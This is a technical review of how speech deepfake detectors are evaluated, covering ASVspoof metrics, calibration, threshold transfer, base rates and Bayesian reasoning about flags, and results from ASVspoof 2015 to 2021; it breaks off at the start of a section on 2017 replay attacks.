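Wang and colleagues, who organise ASVspoof, wrote in 2026 that the EER "may be justified in pilot studies" of whether a detector can separate genuine speech from fakes. They think relying on it after that stage risks neglecting what matters in real use, where someone has to set the threshold in advance and the two kinds of error aren't equally important. For ASVspoof 5, they ranked stand-alone detectors by a cost function instead.

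The argument for keeping the EER is that it measures how well a detector ranks clips, separately from how well someone has set the threshold. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that simple processing of the scores can often fix a bad threshold, while separating real from generated speech more accurately may take a new design and a lot of computing. In *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that ISO standards deprecate the EER, but still consider it a compact summary of how well a system discriminates.

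The EER is also a ceiling on a detector's overall error rate at the best threshold, whatever the mix of genuine and fake clips. At the EER threshold, the detector gets the same share of genuine clips and fakes wrong, so its overall error rate equals the EER for any mix. A user who knows the mix can look for a threshold with a lower error rate and keep the EER threshold if there isn't one. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, derive this ceiling for speaker verification and show that, for one particular mix, even the best threshold does no better than the EER. The guarantee assumes that the user's recordings produce the same spread of scores as the test recordings and that the user sets the threshold correctly.

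## Thresholds fixed in advance and calibration

To set a threshold well, a bank needs labelled recordings similar to the calls its detector will receive. Usually it has only labelled recordings from other sources, so it has to use those to choose the threshold.

### Moving a threshold to new recordings

Zhou and Wang measured how badly a threshold set on one dataset can perform on others. They used an unmodified published detector that combines the XLS-R encoder with AASIST and was trained on ASVspoof 2019. They set its threshold at a score of 4.97, the EER point on ASVspoof 2019 evaluation clips, and applied it to the In-the-Wild clips of public figures and a sample from the "speech deepfake" task of ASVspoof 2021.

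Their main measure is the half total error rate (HTER), the average of the false alarm rate and the missed fake rate at one stated threshold. A program that gives every clip the same verdict has an HTER of 50%.

| Collection | Share of fakes | EER | False alarm rate at 4.97 | Missed fake rate at 4.97 | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 90% | 0.21% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 37% | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
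| ASVspoof 2021 | 96% | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

On In-the-Wild, the detector rejected almost four-fifths of genuine speech. It misclassified about half of all clips, whereas calling every clip real would have misclassified only 37%. A different threshold would have given an HTER of 11.2%, equal to the EER, instead of 39.5%, so about 28 points of the error came from using the wrong threshold. The detector still ranked most genuine clips above most fakes, but it gave genuine clips much lower scores than it had on ASVspoof 2019.

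A detector can also miss fakes when its threshold was set on different data. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, set one threshold for each of 11 public detectors using six pooled collections, then applied those thresholds to synthetic speech in 66 languages. One detector, Nes2Net, caught 99.8% of the fakes in Chechen, 5.8% in English and 0.01% in Catalan. The languages didn't all have the same synthesis systems, but that doesn't explain all of the variation, because Nes2Net's catch rates for English and Polish speech from a single system still differed by 62 percentage points.

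The collection contains no genuine speech, so a high catch rate doesn't prove that a detector works. AASIST3 caught 93% of the English fakes, but its equal error rate (EER) on the six pooled collections was 41%, so it may have been labelling most recordings as fake.

### Seven corrections without labels

Zhou and Wang then tried seven ways to adapt their detector to new recordings without labels. These are the results on In-the-Wild:

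| Correction | EER | False alarm rate | Missed fake rate | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| Standardise the scores | 11.2% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 45.0% |
| Align the average embedding | 11.2% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 46.7% |
| Fit a new boundary to guessed labels | 11.2% | 47.3% | 1.5% | 24.4% |
| Match the spread of the embeddings (CORAL) | 11.1% | 87.2% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| Update averages inside the classifier | 11.2% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 39.3% |
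| Compare with similar unlabelled clips | 60.2% | 77.5% | 43.9% | 60.7% |
| Compare with similar genuine clips from 2019 | 12.1% | 76.1% | 1.2% | 38.6% |

The first three corrections keep the order of the scores, so they can't change the EER, but they can change which clips fall below the threshold. Standardising, which subtracts the collection's average score and divides by the standard deviation, made things worse because the average depends on the mix of genuine and fake clips. Suppose every genuine clip had one score and every fake had a lower one. Genuine clips would then lie 2.9 standard deviations above the average in the 2019 data, where they are rare, but only 0.8 above in the In-the-Wild data, where they are the majority. A threshold suited to the first collection could easily reject them in the second. Aligning the average embedding has the same weakness.

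The correction with guessed labels did best. It treats the quarter of clips with the highest scores as genuine and the quarter with the lowest scores as fake, then fits a boundary between the two groups. About 63% of In-the-Wild clips are genuine, so most of the guesses in both groups were right, and any boundary between the groups would have done better than the old threshold.

Only 4% of the clips in the ASVspoof 2021 sample are genuine, so at least 85% of the top quarter and nearly all of the bottom quarter must have been fake. The correction was therefore mostly separating fakes from other fakes. It accepted every clip, which gives an HTER of 50%.

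The fitting procedure also contributed to that failure. The two guessed groups never overlap, so every boundary in the gap between them separates them perfectly, and the result depends on where the program stops. The first run must have stopped outside the gap, because it accepted every clip and no boundary inside the gap could do that. A second run with more steps gave an HTER of 17.4%, against 17.1% with no correction. By Zhou and Wang's own figures, a boundary at the edge of the top quarter would have caught about 78% of the fakes and kept at least 92% of the genuine clips, for an HTER of about 15% or less. This suggests they are wrong to conclude that no boundary in the gap would have helped.

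CORAL, a correction applied inside the detector, reshapes the embeddings so that their variances and correlations match those from ASVspoof 2019. It raised the HTER on In-the-Wild but lowered it from 17.1% to 15.5% on ASVspoof 2021. Another internal correction, updating the averages and variances that the classifier uses, made almost no difference.

Some corrections adjust a clip's score by comparing it with the scores of similar clips. This method comes from speaker verification, where the comparison recordings all come from people other than the claimed speaker. In an unlabelled collection, the clips most similar to a fake are mostly other fakes, so the adjustment removes the difference that detection depends on, and the EER rose to 60%. When the comparison group was genuine clips from 2019, the adjustment was nearly the same for every clip, so it had little effect.

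Zhou and Wang report results on both collections for only three of the seven corrections, and none of the three lowered the HTER on both. These effects may differ in size elsewhere, since they tested only one detector and one rule for guessing labels. They used all of In-the-Wild, but only four of the nine parts of their copy of the 2019 evaluation set and four of the 80 parts for 2021. Even so, an HTER of 39.5% is too large to be explained by sampling. A bank could have found the problem by testing a few dozen calls it knew were genuine, because most of them would have been rejected.

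### What a mistake costs

The HTER gives both error rates equal weight, but a user may care more about one of them. The detection cost function allows for this:

cost = β × false alarm rate + missed fake rate

The weight β depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common fakes are. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that missing a fake is ten times as serious as rejecting a genuine recording. Out of 1,000 recordings, 950 would be genuine and 50 fake. If a detector got 10% of each group wrong, it would raise 95 false alarms and miss five fakes. Each missed fake counts as ten false alarms, so the five count as 50, and β is 95/50, or 1.90. The false alarm rate gets almost twice the weight of the missed fake rate, even though each false alarm matters much less, because genuine recordings are so much more common.

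A program that calls everything real has a cost of 1, and one that calls everything fake has a cost of 1.90, so a useful detector needs a cost below 1. With these weights, Zhou and Wang's detector would have a cost of 1.50 on In-the-Wild at its old threshold, which is worse than using no detector. At the EER threshold, its cost would be 0.32.

ASVspoof 5 reports the cost at two thresholds. The **minimum cost** uses the best threshold, which the organisers find afterwards with the true labels. The **actual cost** uses a threshold fixed before anyone sees the evaluation data. A high actual cost can mean that the detector separates real from fake speech badly, that the threshold is in the wrong place, or both. If the actual cost is high but the minimum cost is low, the problem is the threshold.

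### Scores as strength of evidence

To fix one threshold for every team, the organisers had to assume that all the scores were on the same scale, and they used the log-likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the recording is genuine, divided by its probability if the recording is fake. Its natural logarithm is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A score of 2.3 means that the evidence is about ten times as probable if the recording is genuine, and −2.3 means that it is about ten times as probable if the recording is fake.

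With scores like these, the error costs and the share of fakes determine the best threshold. ASVspoof 5 assumes 19 genuine recordings for every fake, so after evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L*, the odds that a recording is genuine are 19*L* to 1. Accepting a fake costs 10 and rejecting a genuine recording costs 1, so accepting has the lower expected cost when 19*L* is greater than 10. *L* must therefore be above 0.53, and its logarithm above −0.64, which is −log β. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the general rule.

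A bank that expects one fake in 1,000 calls, with the same costs, would use a threshold of −4.6. If the scores were log-likelihood ratios for its calls, the bank could calculate this threshold without retraining the detector or collecting labelled calls.

The cost of log-likelihood ratios, or C<sub>llr</sub>, measures whether scores are well calibrated. For each genuine clip with score *s*, the penalty is log₂(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), and for each fake it is log₂(1 + e<sup>*s*</sup>). C<sub>llr</sub> averages the penalties within each class, then averages the two results. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily. A genuine clip gets a penalty of 1 if its score is neutral, 0.15 if the score favours "genuine" by 9 to 1, and almost 10 if the score favours "fake" by 999 to 1. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) shows that C<sub>llr</sub> also summarises the cost of decisions across all thresholds, so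 it doesn't depend on how one user weighs the two kinds of error.

A detector can separate real speech from fake well and still have a C<sub>llr</sub> above 1, the value for a detector that always outputs 0. One ASVspoof 5 entry, T17, had a C<sub>llr</sub> of 2.32 but an EER of only 6.0%. Its scores were misleading only if someone read them as log-likelihood ratios. Wang and colleagues, however, write that systems with a C<sub>llr</sub> of 1 or more do no better than a coin toss, and *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) treats values above 1 as a sign of poor calibration and weak discrimination.

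Researchers can separate poor discrimination from poor calibration by finding the order-preserving adjustment of the scores that gives the lowest possible C<sub>llr</sub>. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) explains that the remaining C<sub>llr</sub> reflects discrimination and the reduction reflects calibration. The adjustment needs the true labels of the test clips, so it serves as a standard for comparison that users could not apply to new calls. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) notes that an adjustment fitted to development data would no longer be the best possible on the evaluation data.

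### T45 and T27

The best and third-best entries in the open version of ASVspoof 5's detection task show how far the measures can disagree:

| | T45 | T27 |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 2.59% | 3.42% |
| Minimum cost | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Actual cost | 1.000 | 0.138 |
| C<sub>llr</sub> | 0.79 | 0.19 |

T45 won because the ranking used the minimum cost. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a weighted combination of 12 detectors. Its final scores ran from 0 to 1, and the organisers' threshold was −0.64, so every clip was classified as real. At that threshold, the false alarm rate was 0%, the missed fake rate was 100%, and the cost was exactly 1.

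Wang and colleagues also calculated the cost for other assumed shares of fakes, from 0.1% to 99.9%, and adjusted the threshold to match. For much of that range, T45 did no better than accepting or rejecting everything, because its scores could separate clips only if the threshold fell between 0 and 1. With the challenge's costs, that happens only when the user expects about 9% to 21% of recordings to be fake.

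The 0-to-1 scale also explains most of T45's C<sub>llr</sub>. Even a detector that gave every genuine clip a 1 and every fake a 0 would have a C<sub>llr</sub> of 0.73, because 0 and 1 are weak evidence when read as log-likelihood ratios.

Stourbe, Miara and colleagues (2024), who developed T27, describe its calibration in *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection*. They set aside about three-quarters of the development set to calibrate the scores and combine their three detectors. They used logistic regression, which finds the weights and constant that make the combined score behave most like a log-likelihood ratio on labelled clips. T27's actual cost was still about 50% above its minimum, so its calibration was good but not perfect.

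T45's problem was common. Fourteen of the 34 entries in the open version, including three of the top four, had an actual cost of 1.000. One detector from Rohdin and colleagues had a minimum cost of 0.085 and an actual cost of 0.110 on the development set. When they rescaled its scores to a 0 to 1 range and averaged them with those of two other detectors, the minimum cost fell to 0.069 but the actual cost rose to 1.000. This improved their position in a ranking by minimum cost but made the scores useless at the organisers' threshold.

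These detectors might still have been usable with a different threshold, despite their actual cost of 1. The challenge encouraged log-likelihood ratios but didn't require them, and a user of T45 would have chosen a threshold between 0 and 1. The published results don't show how well such a threshold would have worked.

### Repairing the scores

Wang and colleagues corrected most of T45's miscalibration with one formula. If *y* is the probability that a clip is genuine, the logit, log(*y*/(1 − *y*)), converts it into a score that can be any positive or negative number. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.1 becomes −2.2. The organisers' threshold of −0.64, which was below T45's original scale, then corresponds to a probability of 0.34. The order of the clips doesn't change, so the EER and the minimum cost don't either. But the cost at thresholds fixed in advance fell sharply,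 to nearly what the best possible order-preserving adjustment would achieve.

The logit works only if the original scores behave like probabilities. Wang and colleagues inferred from the range of T45's scores that they probably did, and used the formula as a demonstration. They also tested it on the same evaluation clips where the problem had appeared. A score of 0.9 could mean something different with another phone line or synthesis system, and the logit would carry that error over to the new scale.

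Zhou and Wang's detector scores a clip by the difference between its outputs for "real" and "fake", which is already the logit of its probability that the clip is genuine. It still rejected 78.7% of genuine speech on In-the-Wild.

Logistic regression is more flexible, but it too learns from one set of recordings. Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026), in *WeDefense*, calibrated a detector on the ASVspoof 5 development set and then tested it on the evaluation set, which has different speakers and attacks and adds audio compression:

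| | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost before calibration | 0.121 | 0.417 |
| Actual cost after calibration | 0.047 | 0.224 |
| C<sub>llr</sub> before calibration | 0.403 | 1.279 |
| C<sub>llr</sub> after calibration | 0.076 | 0.564 |

Calibration helped on both sets, but the results were much worse on the evaluation set. Most of the increase in actual cost probably came from poorer discrimination, since the EER also rose, from 1.2% to 8.1%. With an EER of 8.1%, even the EER threshold would have a cost of 0.23, so the calibrated threshold still worked fairly well. The observed C<sub>llr</sub>, however, was roughly twice the value of about 0.29 that a perfectly calibrated detector with that EER would have if its scores followed bell curves of equal width. Users with other costs, or other expectations about how common fakes are, might therefore have got poor thresholds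 from the same scores.

### When a detector guards a voice-recognition system

A bank that checks customers by voice has a speaker verification system as well as a detector, and the two can compensate for each other's mistakes. If a clone sounds nothing like the customer, the verification system will probably reject it even if the detector doesn't. *t-DCF* (2018) argues that a detector's EER therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the two systems work together, and proposes a tandem detection cost function.

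The tandem cost covers three kinds of caller: the rightful customer, another person using their own voice, and a fake. For each kind of mistake, *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) multiplies the cost of the mistake by how common the kind of caller involved is and how often the combined system makes the mistake, then adds up the results. The calculation treats the decisions of the spoofing countermeasure and the speaker verification system as independent.

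Some systems give only one final score, so ASVspoof 5 ranked entries in its verification task by a version of the cost that doesn't need separate scores for the two parts. It also reported the tandem EER, the error rate at the pair of thresholds where all three kinds of caller are misjudged equally often. The choice of measure can change the ranking. In the closed version of the task, T24 beat T47 on the cost used for ranking (0.295 against 0.317), but T47 had the lower tandem cost (0.526 against 0.618). Both costs are calculated at the thresholds that turned out best on the test data, so a bank would still have to test how well thresholds chosen in advance work on its own calls.

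## Base rates

Even if the bank chooses its threshold well, most of its alarms may be false. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of incoming calls that are fake. When nearly all calls are genuine, wrongly flagging a small fraction of them can produce far more alarms than the fake calls do.

### The chance that a flagged call is fake

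Suppose the bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, and its detector gets 5% of each kind wrong:

| | Flagged as fake | Accepted as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All calls | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged calls (1.9%) are fake, even though the detector classifies 95% of all calls correctly.

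Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates. Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the share of fakes that the detector flags and *F* for its false alarm rate. Calls that are both fake and flagged make up *bH* of the total, and calls that are genuine and flagged make up (1 − *b*)*F*. So:

chance that a flagged call is fake = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Odds are often easier to work with. A flag multiplies the odds that a call is fake by *H*/*F*. Here the odds start at 1 to 999, and the flag multiplies them by 95/5, or 19. The new odds are 19 to 999, which is again a probability of 1.9%.

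Half of the flags would be right if the detector raised as many false alarms as it caught fakes. If it still caught 95 fakes, it could wrongly flag only 95 of the 99,900 genuine calls, a false alarm rate of just under 0.1%. But a threshold that strict would also miss more fakes. If the scores for genuine and fake calls follow bell curves of equal width, half of the flags are right at a false alarm rate of 0.05%, where the detector catches only 50 of the 100 fakes.

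Listeners do much worse. The players in Müller and Choong's game labelled 71.2% of fakes and 35.9% of real recordings as fake, so a player's judgment that a recording is fake only about doubles the odds that it is. On the bank's calls, those rates would produce 71 correct flags and about 35,900 false alarms, so 0.2% of the flags would be right.

The base rate rises if somebody has already narrowed down the recordings. It might be 1% among calls that ask the bank to send a large sum to a new account, and 50% among clips that a fact-checker already has reason to doubt. These are the shares of flags that would be right:

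| Share of recordings that are fake | Detector with 5% errors | Listener from the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 66% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) does a similar calculation for a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate conversations. When one conversation in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the interruptions are justified. This share falls to 8.3% when one in 1,000 is an attack and 0.9% when one in 10,000 is. The paper recommends that developers report the share for a range of base rates, because the true rate is rarely known.

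### How test sets differ from use

About 80% of the clips in ASVspoof 5's evaluation set are fake, by Wang and colleagues' count, so a program that called every clip fake would be about 80% accurate. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark in which 79% of the images are fake, three models called almost every real image fake. A bias toward calling images fake inflates accuracy on a set like that.

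Most listener studies use equal numbers of real and fake clips, and so does a benchmark for commercial detectors run by the company Podonos. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce its October 2026 results for 28 detectors, each at its default threshold. They work for Neural Defend, whose two detectors came first, and most of the companies ran their own detectors and sent in the answers. The last column below applies five detectors' error rates to a setting where one recording in 1,000 is fake:

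| Detector | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Missed fake rate | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M (Neural Defend) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | Roughly half |
| Pindrop | 95.1% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Reality Defender | 71.3% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| NII AntiDeepfake | 70.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% | 9% |
| LCNN-LFCC | 50.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Reality Defender and NII AntiDeepfake have nearly the same accuracy, but a flag from AntiDeepfake would be about 50 times as likely to be right. It would also be more reliable than a flag from Pindrop, though AntiDeepfake misses more than half of the fakes. (Reality Defender's figures cover only the 83% of clips that it accepted.)

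The figure for ARCAS is very uncertain because it made only three errors. If all three were false alarms, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.39%, and the share of its flags that are correct could be from a fifth to almost four-fifths. The genuine clips were also recordings of people reading aloud. Podonos has released versions of the test that simulate phone lines, but had published no results for them as of that release.

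Accuracy, precision (the share of flagged clips that are fake) and F1 (which combines precision with the share of fakes caught) all depend on the mix of real and fake clips. LCNN-LFCC flags every clip as fake, yet its F1 of 0.667 is higher than AntiDeepfake's 0.584. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* attributes the accuracy of detectors that give every clip the same answer to the even split between real and fake clips.

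The false alarm rate and the missed fake rate don't depend on the proportion of fakes in the data, and neither do measures built from them, such as the EER, the HTER, d′ and the area under the ROC curve. The ASVspoof 5 cost function does include a base rate, but it uses the assumed 5% rather than the 80% in the data.

These measures can still change if the genuine recordings are of a different kind. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector that had a perfect score in three of a challenge's four test categories. In the fourth, which its developers had never seen, it wrongly flagged 11.25% of the real recordings. They suspect that a rule they had added about the files' sample rate caused the errors. At that false alarm rate, the bank would wrongly flag more than 11,000 of its 100,000 calls.

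Some detectors report a percentage, which depends on an assumed base rate. About 90% of the clips in the ASVspoof 5 training set are fake. Suppose a developer trains a detector on them without correcting for this, and its probabilities are accurate for that mix. The detector would then rate a clip with no evidence either way as "90% likely to be fake". On the bank's phone line, the chance that such a clip is fake would be 0.1%.

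### How common are fakes?

Official figures for phone fraud count complaints, and nobody knows how many calls each complaint represents. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI in 2025, which is 2.2% of the 1,008,597 total complaints reported by PPC Land. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts losses to "distress" scams, in which criminals may clone the voice of a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million, compared with $893 million for all complaints involving AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low.

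A share of complaints is a poor guide to the share of calls. *PITCH* (2024), a paper on checking suspicious callers, puts the number of scam robocalls in the United States in 2022 at 50.5 billion. If there were 1,000 cloned-voice calls for every AI complaint in 2025, there would be about 22 million such calls, or one for every 2,300 of those robocalls. Including ordinary calls would make the share smaller. This very rough guess suggests that one in 1,000 may be too high a rate for fraudulent clones among all phone calls.

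Companies use synthetic speech for phone menus and appointment reminders, so the base rate for fraud on phone calls can be much lower than the base rate for synthetic speech. A detector that flags a pharmacy's automated reminder as synthetic is correct, but the flag is not useful as a fraud warning.

Companies that sell protection publish more alarming numbers. According to the headline of a Hiya press release cited in University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Deepfaked Audio used in Court Cases*, deepfake voice calls hit one in four Americans. Hiya, which has a detector in the Podonos benchmark, sells call protection, so it gains customers if people think such calls are common. Even if the figure is right, it is a share of people, not of calls. If every American received 1,000 calls in a year, and one in four Americans received a single deepfake call, one call in 4,000 would be fake.

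Ho and colleagues cite a roughly 40-fold rise in deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2024, from reports by Sumsub, which sells identity checks. A growth rate gives a base rate only if the starting level is known. If one call in a million were fake at the start, a 40-fold rise would bring the rate to only one in 25,000.

A company could try to estimate the base rate from its own detector's flags, using this formula:

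*b* = (share of calls flagged − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

The bank's detector flagged 5.09% of calls. With *H* at 95% and *F* at 5%, the formula correctly gives 0.1% as the share of fakes. If the bank wrongly believed *F* was 4.5%, it would get 0.65%, more than six times the true share. If it believed *F* was 5.5%, it would get a negative number. When fakes are rare, this method works only if the false alarm rate on those same calls is known almost exactly.

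Recordings that reach fact-checkers are different because somebody already suspects them. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. About a third of the cases the force analysed involved authentic media that people had falsely called AI-generated (WITNESS, 2026). The other two-thirds weren't necessarily fake, since some cases end without an answer. The figure also covers images and video as well as audio. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* reports that four of six high-impact cases the force investigated in depth in 2023 were audio fakes, but the experts had picked those six from dozens of clips.

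Comparable counts for courts and social media platforms don't seem to exist. A platform could produce one by investigating a random sample of its audio. Counting only the clips that users report would give the base rate among suspicious clips, which is probably much higher than the rate across all its audio.

### Do people miss more fakes when fakes are rare?

The best evidence comes from experiments in which people look for objects in pictures. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects, in a task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that when targets are rare, people mostly become more reluctant to report one (a shift in criterion, in signal detection theory),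 while their ability to see it (d′) changes little.

Such a shift can be reasonable. A listener who wants to be right as often as possible should say "fake" only when the evidence outweighs the odds that the clip is real, which puts the best criterion at:

c = ln((1 − *b*)/*b*) / d′

With the players' d′ of 0.92 and a base rate of 10%, c is 2.4, and a listener who follows this rule catches fewer than 3% of fakes. At a base rate of 1%, the same listener should almost never say "fake". People who miss most fakes when fakes are rare may therefore be acting sensibly, as long as a missed fake is no worse than a false alarm.

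Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people who saw dots ranging from purple to blue started calling some of the purple ones blue when blue dots became rare. Listeners who hear fewer obvious fakes might likewise begin to doubt slightly odd real voices.

Neither experiment used speech, and speech experiments that change only the share of fakes are hard to find. The closest ones change what listeners expect. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) combined an online survey about fake speech with Zoom interviews in which people heard a synthetic voice without warning. Synthetic voices didn't consistently fool people in the survey. The interviews are closer to a real scam, but they also distract people and give them a reason to trust the speaker, so comparing them with the survey can't isolate the effect of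 rarity.

### Real recordings called fake

*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a court case against protesters in Georgia in which a detection tool wrongly flagged a video. Someone had blurred parts of the picture and circled an important area in red, and the tool flagged these edits as signs of AI. Experts from the response force recognised them as ordinary editing. If the court had relied on the tool alone, it might have treated genuine evidence as fabricated.

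When audio is leaked, the person on the recording is often the one who claims it is fake. In April 2023, K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released two clips in which a state minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to criticise his own party's leaders. The Quint reports that Thiagarajan called the recording "fabricated" and "machine generated". Analysts from the response force ran three independent tests. They reached no conclusion about the first clip but judged the second authentic. Rest of World, which had asked for the analysis, reports that the detection company Reality Defender also thought the second clip was probably real, partly because of its broken sentences and filler words.

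A denial like this is weak evidence, because a politician has a reason to deny a damaging recording whether or not it is real. If politicians deny 95% of fake recordings and 80% of damaging real ones, a denial multiplies the odds that the recording is fake by only about 1.2.

Detectors can also give conflicting results for the same clip. DW tested an alleged recording of the American politician JD Vance. One platform gave a 90–100% likelihood that it was fake, while a tool from Hiya gave a 47% chance that it was AI-generated. Most of the tools pointed to a fake, so the recording probably was one, but a journalist who had used only Hiya's tool would have learned almost nothing.

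Long recordings give a detector more chances to be wrong. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine segments has a 26% chance of flagging at least one segment in a genuine 30-segment recording, assuming independent errors. In a report published by Criterio (2026), analysts of leaked Honduran audio classified one file as probably real even though their detector gave it a single high score, near the 1:56 mark.

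The error rates for some recordings are unknown, so Bayes' rule can't be applied to them. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a leaked walkie-talkie transmission from Sudan that detectors couldn't handle because their training data included no such audio. The analysts reported low confidence, which anlen considers better than a bad answer.

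### What to do with a flag

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is easy and does little harm. Suppose a voicemail asks the father for $2,000 and has a 1.9% chance of being fake. If he pays without checking, he loses about $38 on average, while calling his daughter takes a minute. But a journalist who publicly accuses someone of faking a recording, or a judge who excludes one from a trial, can do serious harm if the flag is wrong, so they need much stronger evidence.

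A request for money is also evidence that a voicemail is fake. If nearly all fake voicemails ask for money but only one in 200 genuine ones does, the request multiplies the odds of a fake by about 200. If one in 1,000 voicemails is fake, the request raises the chance to 17% before any analysis of the sound. Ho and colleagues suggest using such evidence by limiting some checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

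The bank could also run a second detector on its 5,090 flagged calls. If the second detector has the same 5% error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 fakes and 250 genuine calls will still be flagged, so 27% of the flagged calls will be fake. Two detectors trained on similar recordings are unlikely to make independent mistakes, since a bad microphone may cause errors in both. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 3.5% of the calls still flagged would be fake.

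Calling back on a known number is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. Asking a question that only the real person could answer has the same advantage. Ho and colleagues mention an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the recipient asked such a question. PITCH proposes audio challenges for suspicious callers, with people and software judging the responses together. The challenges make cloning harder, but the judges still rely on sound and could share some of the first detector's mistakes.

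Developers can help users by reporting how many fakes a detector catches at a fixed, low false alarm rate. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which isn't specific to speech, reports this at a false alarm rate of 1%. Even that rate would be too high for the bank, because it would produce 999 false alarms in 100,000 calls. If the detector caught all 100 fakes, only 9% of its flags would be right. A bank like this needs to know how many fakes the detector catches at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or lower, on calls like its own.

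## Detector results from ASVspoof 2015 to 2021

A bank's calls will include voices, phones and synthesis systems that a detector's developers had no recordings of. The ASVspoof organisers imitate this by keeping some kinds of recording out of the training data. They kept out different kinds in different rounds, and the equal error rates (EERs) also changed. The baseline in this table is a detector that the organisers supplied for comparison, and "attack" is their word for a method of producing fakes.

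| Round and task | New in the final test | Best baseline EER | Best entry's EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, synthetic speech | Five unfamiliar attacks | None supplied | 1.2% |
| 2017, replay | Many more rooms and devices | 24.8% | 6.7% |
| 2019, synthetic speech | 11 unfamiliar attacks | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| 2019, replay | New rooms, all simulated | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| 2021, synthetic speech by phone | Phone and internet calls | 9.3% | 1.3% |
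| 2021, replay | Real rooms | 38.1% | 24.3% |
| 2021, deepfake | New speech collections and compression | 22.4% | 15.6% |

The rows can't be read as a trend in detector performance, because the test changed each time. The best EER on replayed recordings was 6.7% in 2017, when the recordings contained real background noise, 0.4% in 2019, when they were noiseless simulations, and 24.3% in 2021, when they came from real rooms again. The 2015 figure is an average EER over ten attacks, while the later ones are pooled EERs.

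### 2015: familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Before ASVspoof, most researchers trained and tested a detector on fakes made by the same method. *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) describes a test designed to prevent this. The organisers made fakes with seven voice conversion and three text-to-speech systems. They gave teams examples from five of these systems for training and used the other five only in the evaluation set.

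Sixteen teams entered ASVspoof 2015. Their average equal error rate (EER) was 3.3% on familiar attacks, which were in the training data, and 9.3% on unfamiliar ones. The winning team had an EER of 0.4% on the familiar attacks and 2.0% on the unfamiliar ones. Another team had 0.003% on the familiar attacks but 5.2% on the unfamiliar ones.

Much of this difference seems to come from one attack, S10, which used the open-source program MaryTTS to join short pieces of real recordings, a method called unit selection. The other nine attacks all generated their audio with a vocoder, and eight of them used the same one. A detector could do well on those nine by learning to recognize vocoder output, but this would not help it detect S10. Wu and colleagues report error rates near 50% for S10.

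Averaging error rates over the five unfamiliar attacks hid how serious the problem with S10 was. The team that averaged 5.2% could have had an EER of 26% on S10 and no errors on the other four. S10 was also the most effective attack on a speaker verification system, raising its EER from 0.4% to 45.8%, so a fraudster would probably choose it.

### 2017: replayed recordings

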